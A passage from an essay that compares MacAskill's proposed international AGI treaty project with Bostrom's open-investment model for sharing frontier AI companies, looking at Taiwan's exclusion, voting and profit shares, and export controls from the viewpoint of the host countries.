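Another weakness is that the treaty would be temporary, with a permanent arrangement due by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever came first. If AGI arrived soon and the American economy then doubled every year, it could be 32 times as large by the deadline. The hosts would have to renegotiate when their chips mattered least. They would do better to insist that the original terms continue until all the founders agree to change them.

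MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could still apply as an ordinary member, under the name Chinese Taipei, but it would have no founder's veto or share of the weights. This is a poor offer to the country that makes most of the chips, particularly as the plan relies on TSMC to expand production. The exclusion might be justified if China joined and stopped racing, but if China stayed out, the project would have slighted its most important supplier and gained nothing from it.

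The United States would get first claim on advanced chips, help with the costs and access to foreign talent. MacAskill adds that allies could threaten to withhold chips or supply China, and argues that such threats need not be very credible because the demands on the United States are modest. That argument is reasonable for the voting rules, which leave the United States in charge of most decisions, but much less convincing for foreign switches in American data centres.

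American officials could also object that nine governments would make decisions slowly and leak secrets more easily, and MacAskill accepts both risks. AI companies would probably resist a ban on their own frontier training. MacAskill thinks the project is more likely if American leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion, but that expectation could also persuade them to keep the technology to themselves.

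### Bostrom's open investment

Bostrom prefers to keep AI development in ordinary companies and let people and governments worldwide buy shares. Governments would regulate the companies, and the United States would promise not to nationalise them, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreigners to sell. The model could involve one dominant company or several competing ones.

Bostrom mainly argues that property rights are old and well tested, while a new international body would take years to set up and might not survive under strain. Rich and powerful Americans would also own shares and resist a seizure that threatened their own wealth. Foreign shareholders would therefore have influential Americans on their side, which could protect them better than a treaty that few Americans cared about.

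Under the model, a shareholder's part of the profits need not match its part of the votes. In one illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each, a second class carries 10 and a third carries 1,000, so a host could be entitled to a large part of the profits and have almost no say over what the company did. Bostrom suggests a limit of perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. In the two-period example, a free 20 per cent claim on the leader's 900 would raise the host's later income from 50 to 230, still well short of 400.

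Hosts would find this easier to join than MacAskill's project. Taiwan could buy shares on the same terms as Japan, and nobody would have to settle Taiwan's legal status first. But the American government could still restrict exports of AI, as Bostrom acknowledges, so a South Korean pension fund could own part of a model that South Korean hospitals were not allowed to use. Most of the corporate tax would also go to the United States.

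Washington would still object that it would give up some of its power to take over a company in an emergency, and that the purest version of the model would let Chinese investors buy in. Bostrom replies that the government could still stop unsafe products, vet staff and control exports, and that rivals with a stake in American success might race a little less hard. That should reassure Washington more than it reassures the hosts, since the powers the government would keep are the ones the hosts have most reason to fear.

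Bostrom also suggests that the United States could offer the shares with the most votes to countries that help enforce its export controls. Japan and the Netherlands already help, and neither has publicly asked for a stake in an American AI company in return.
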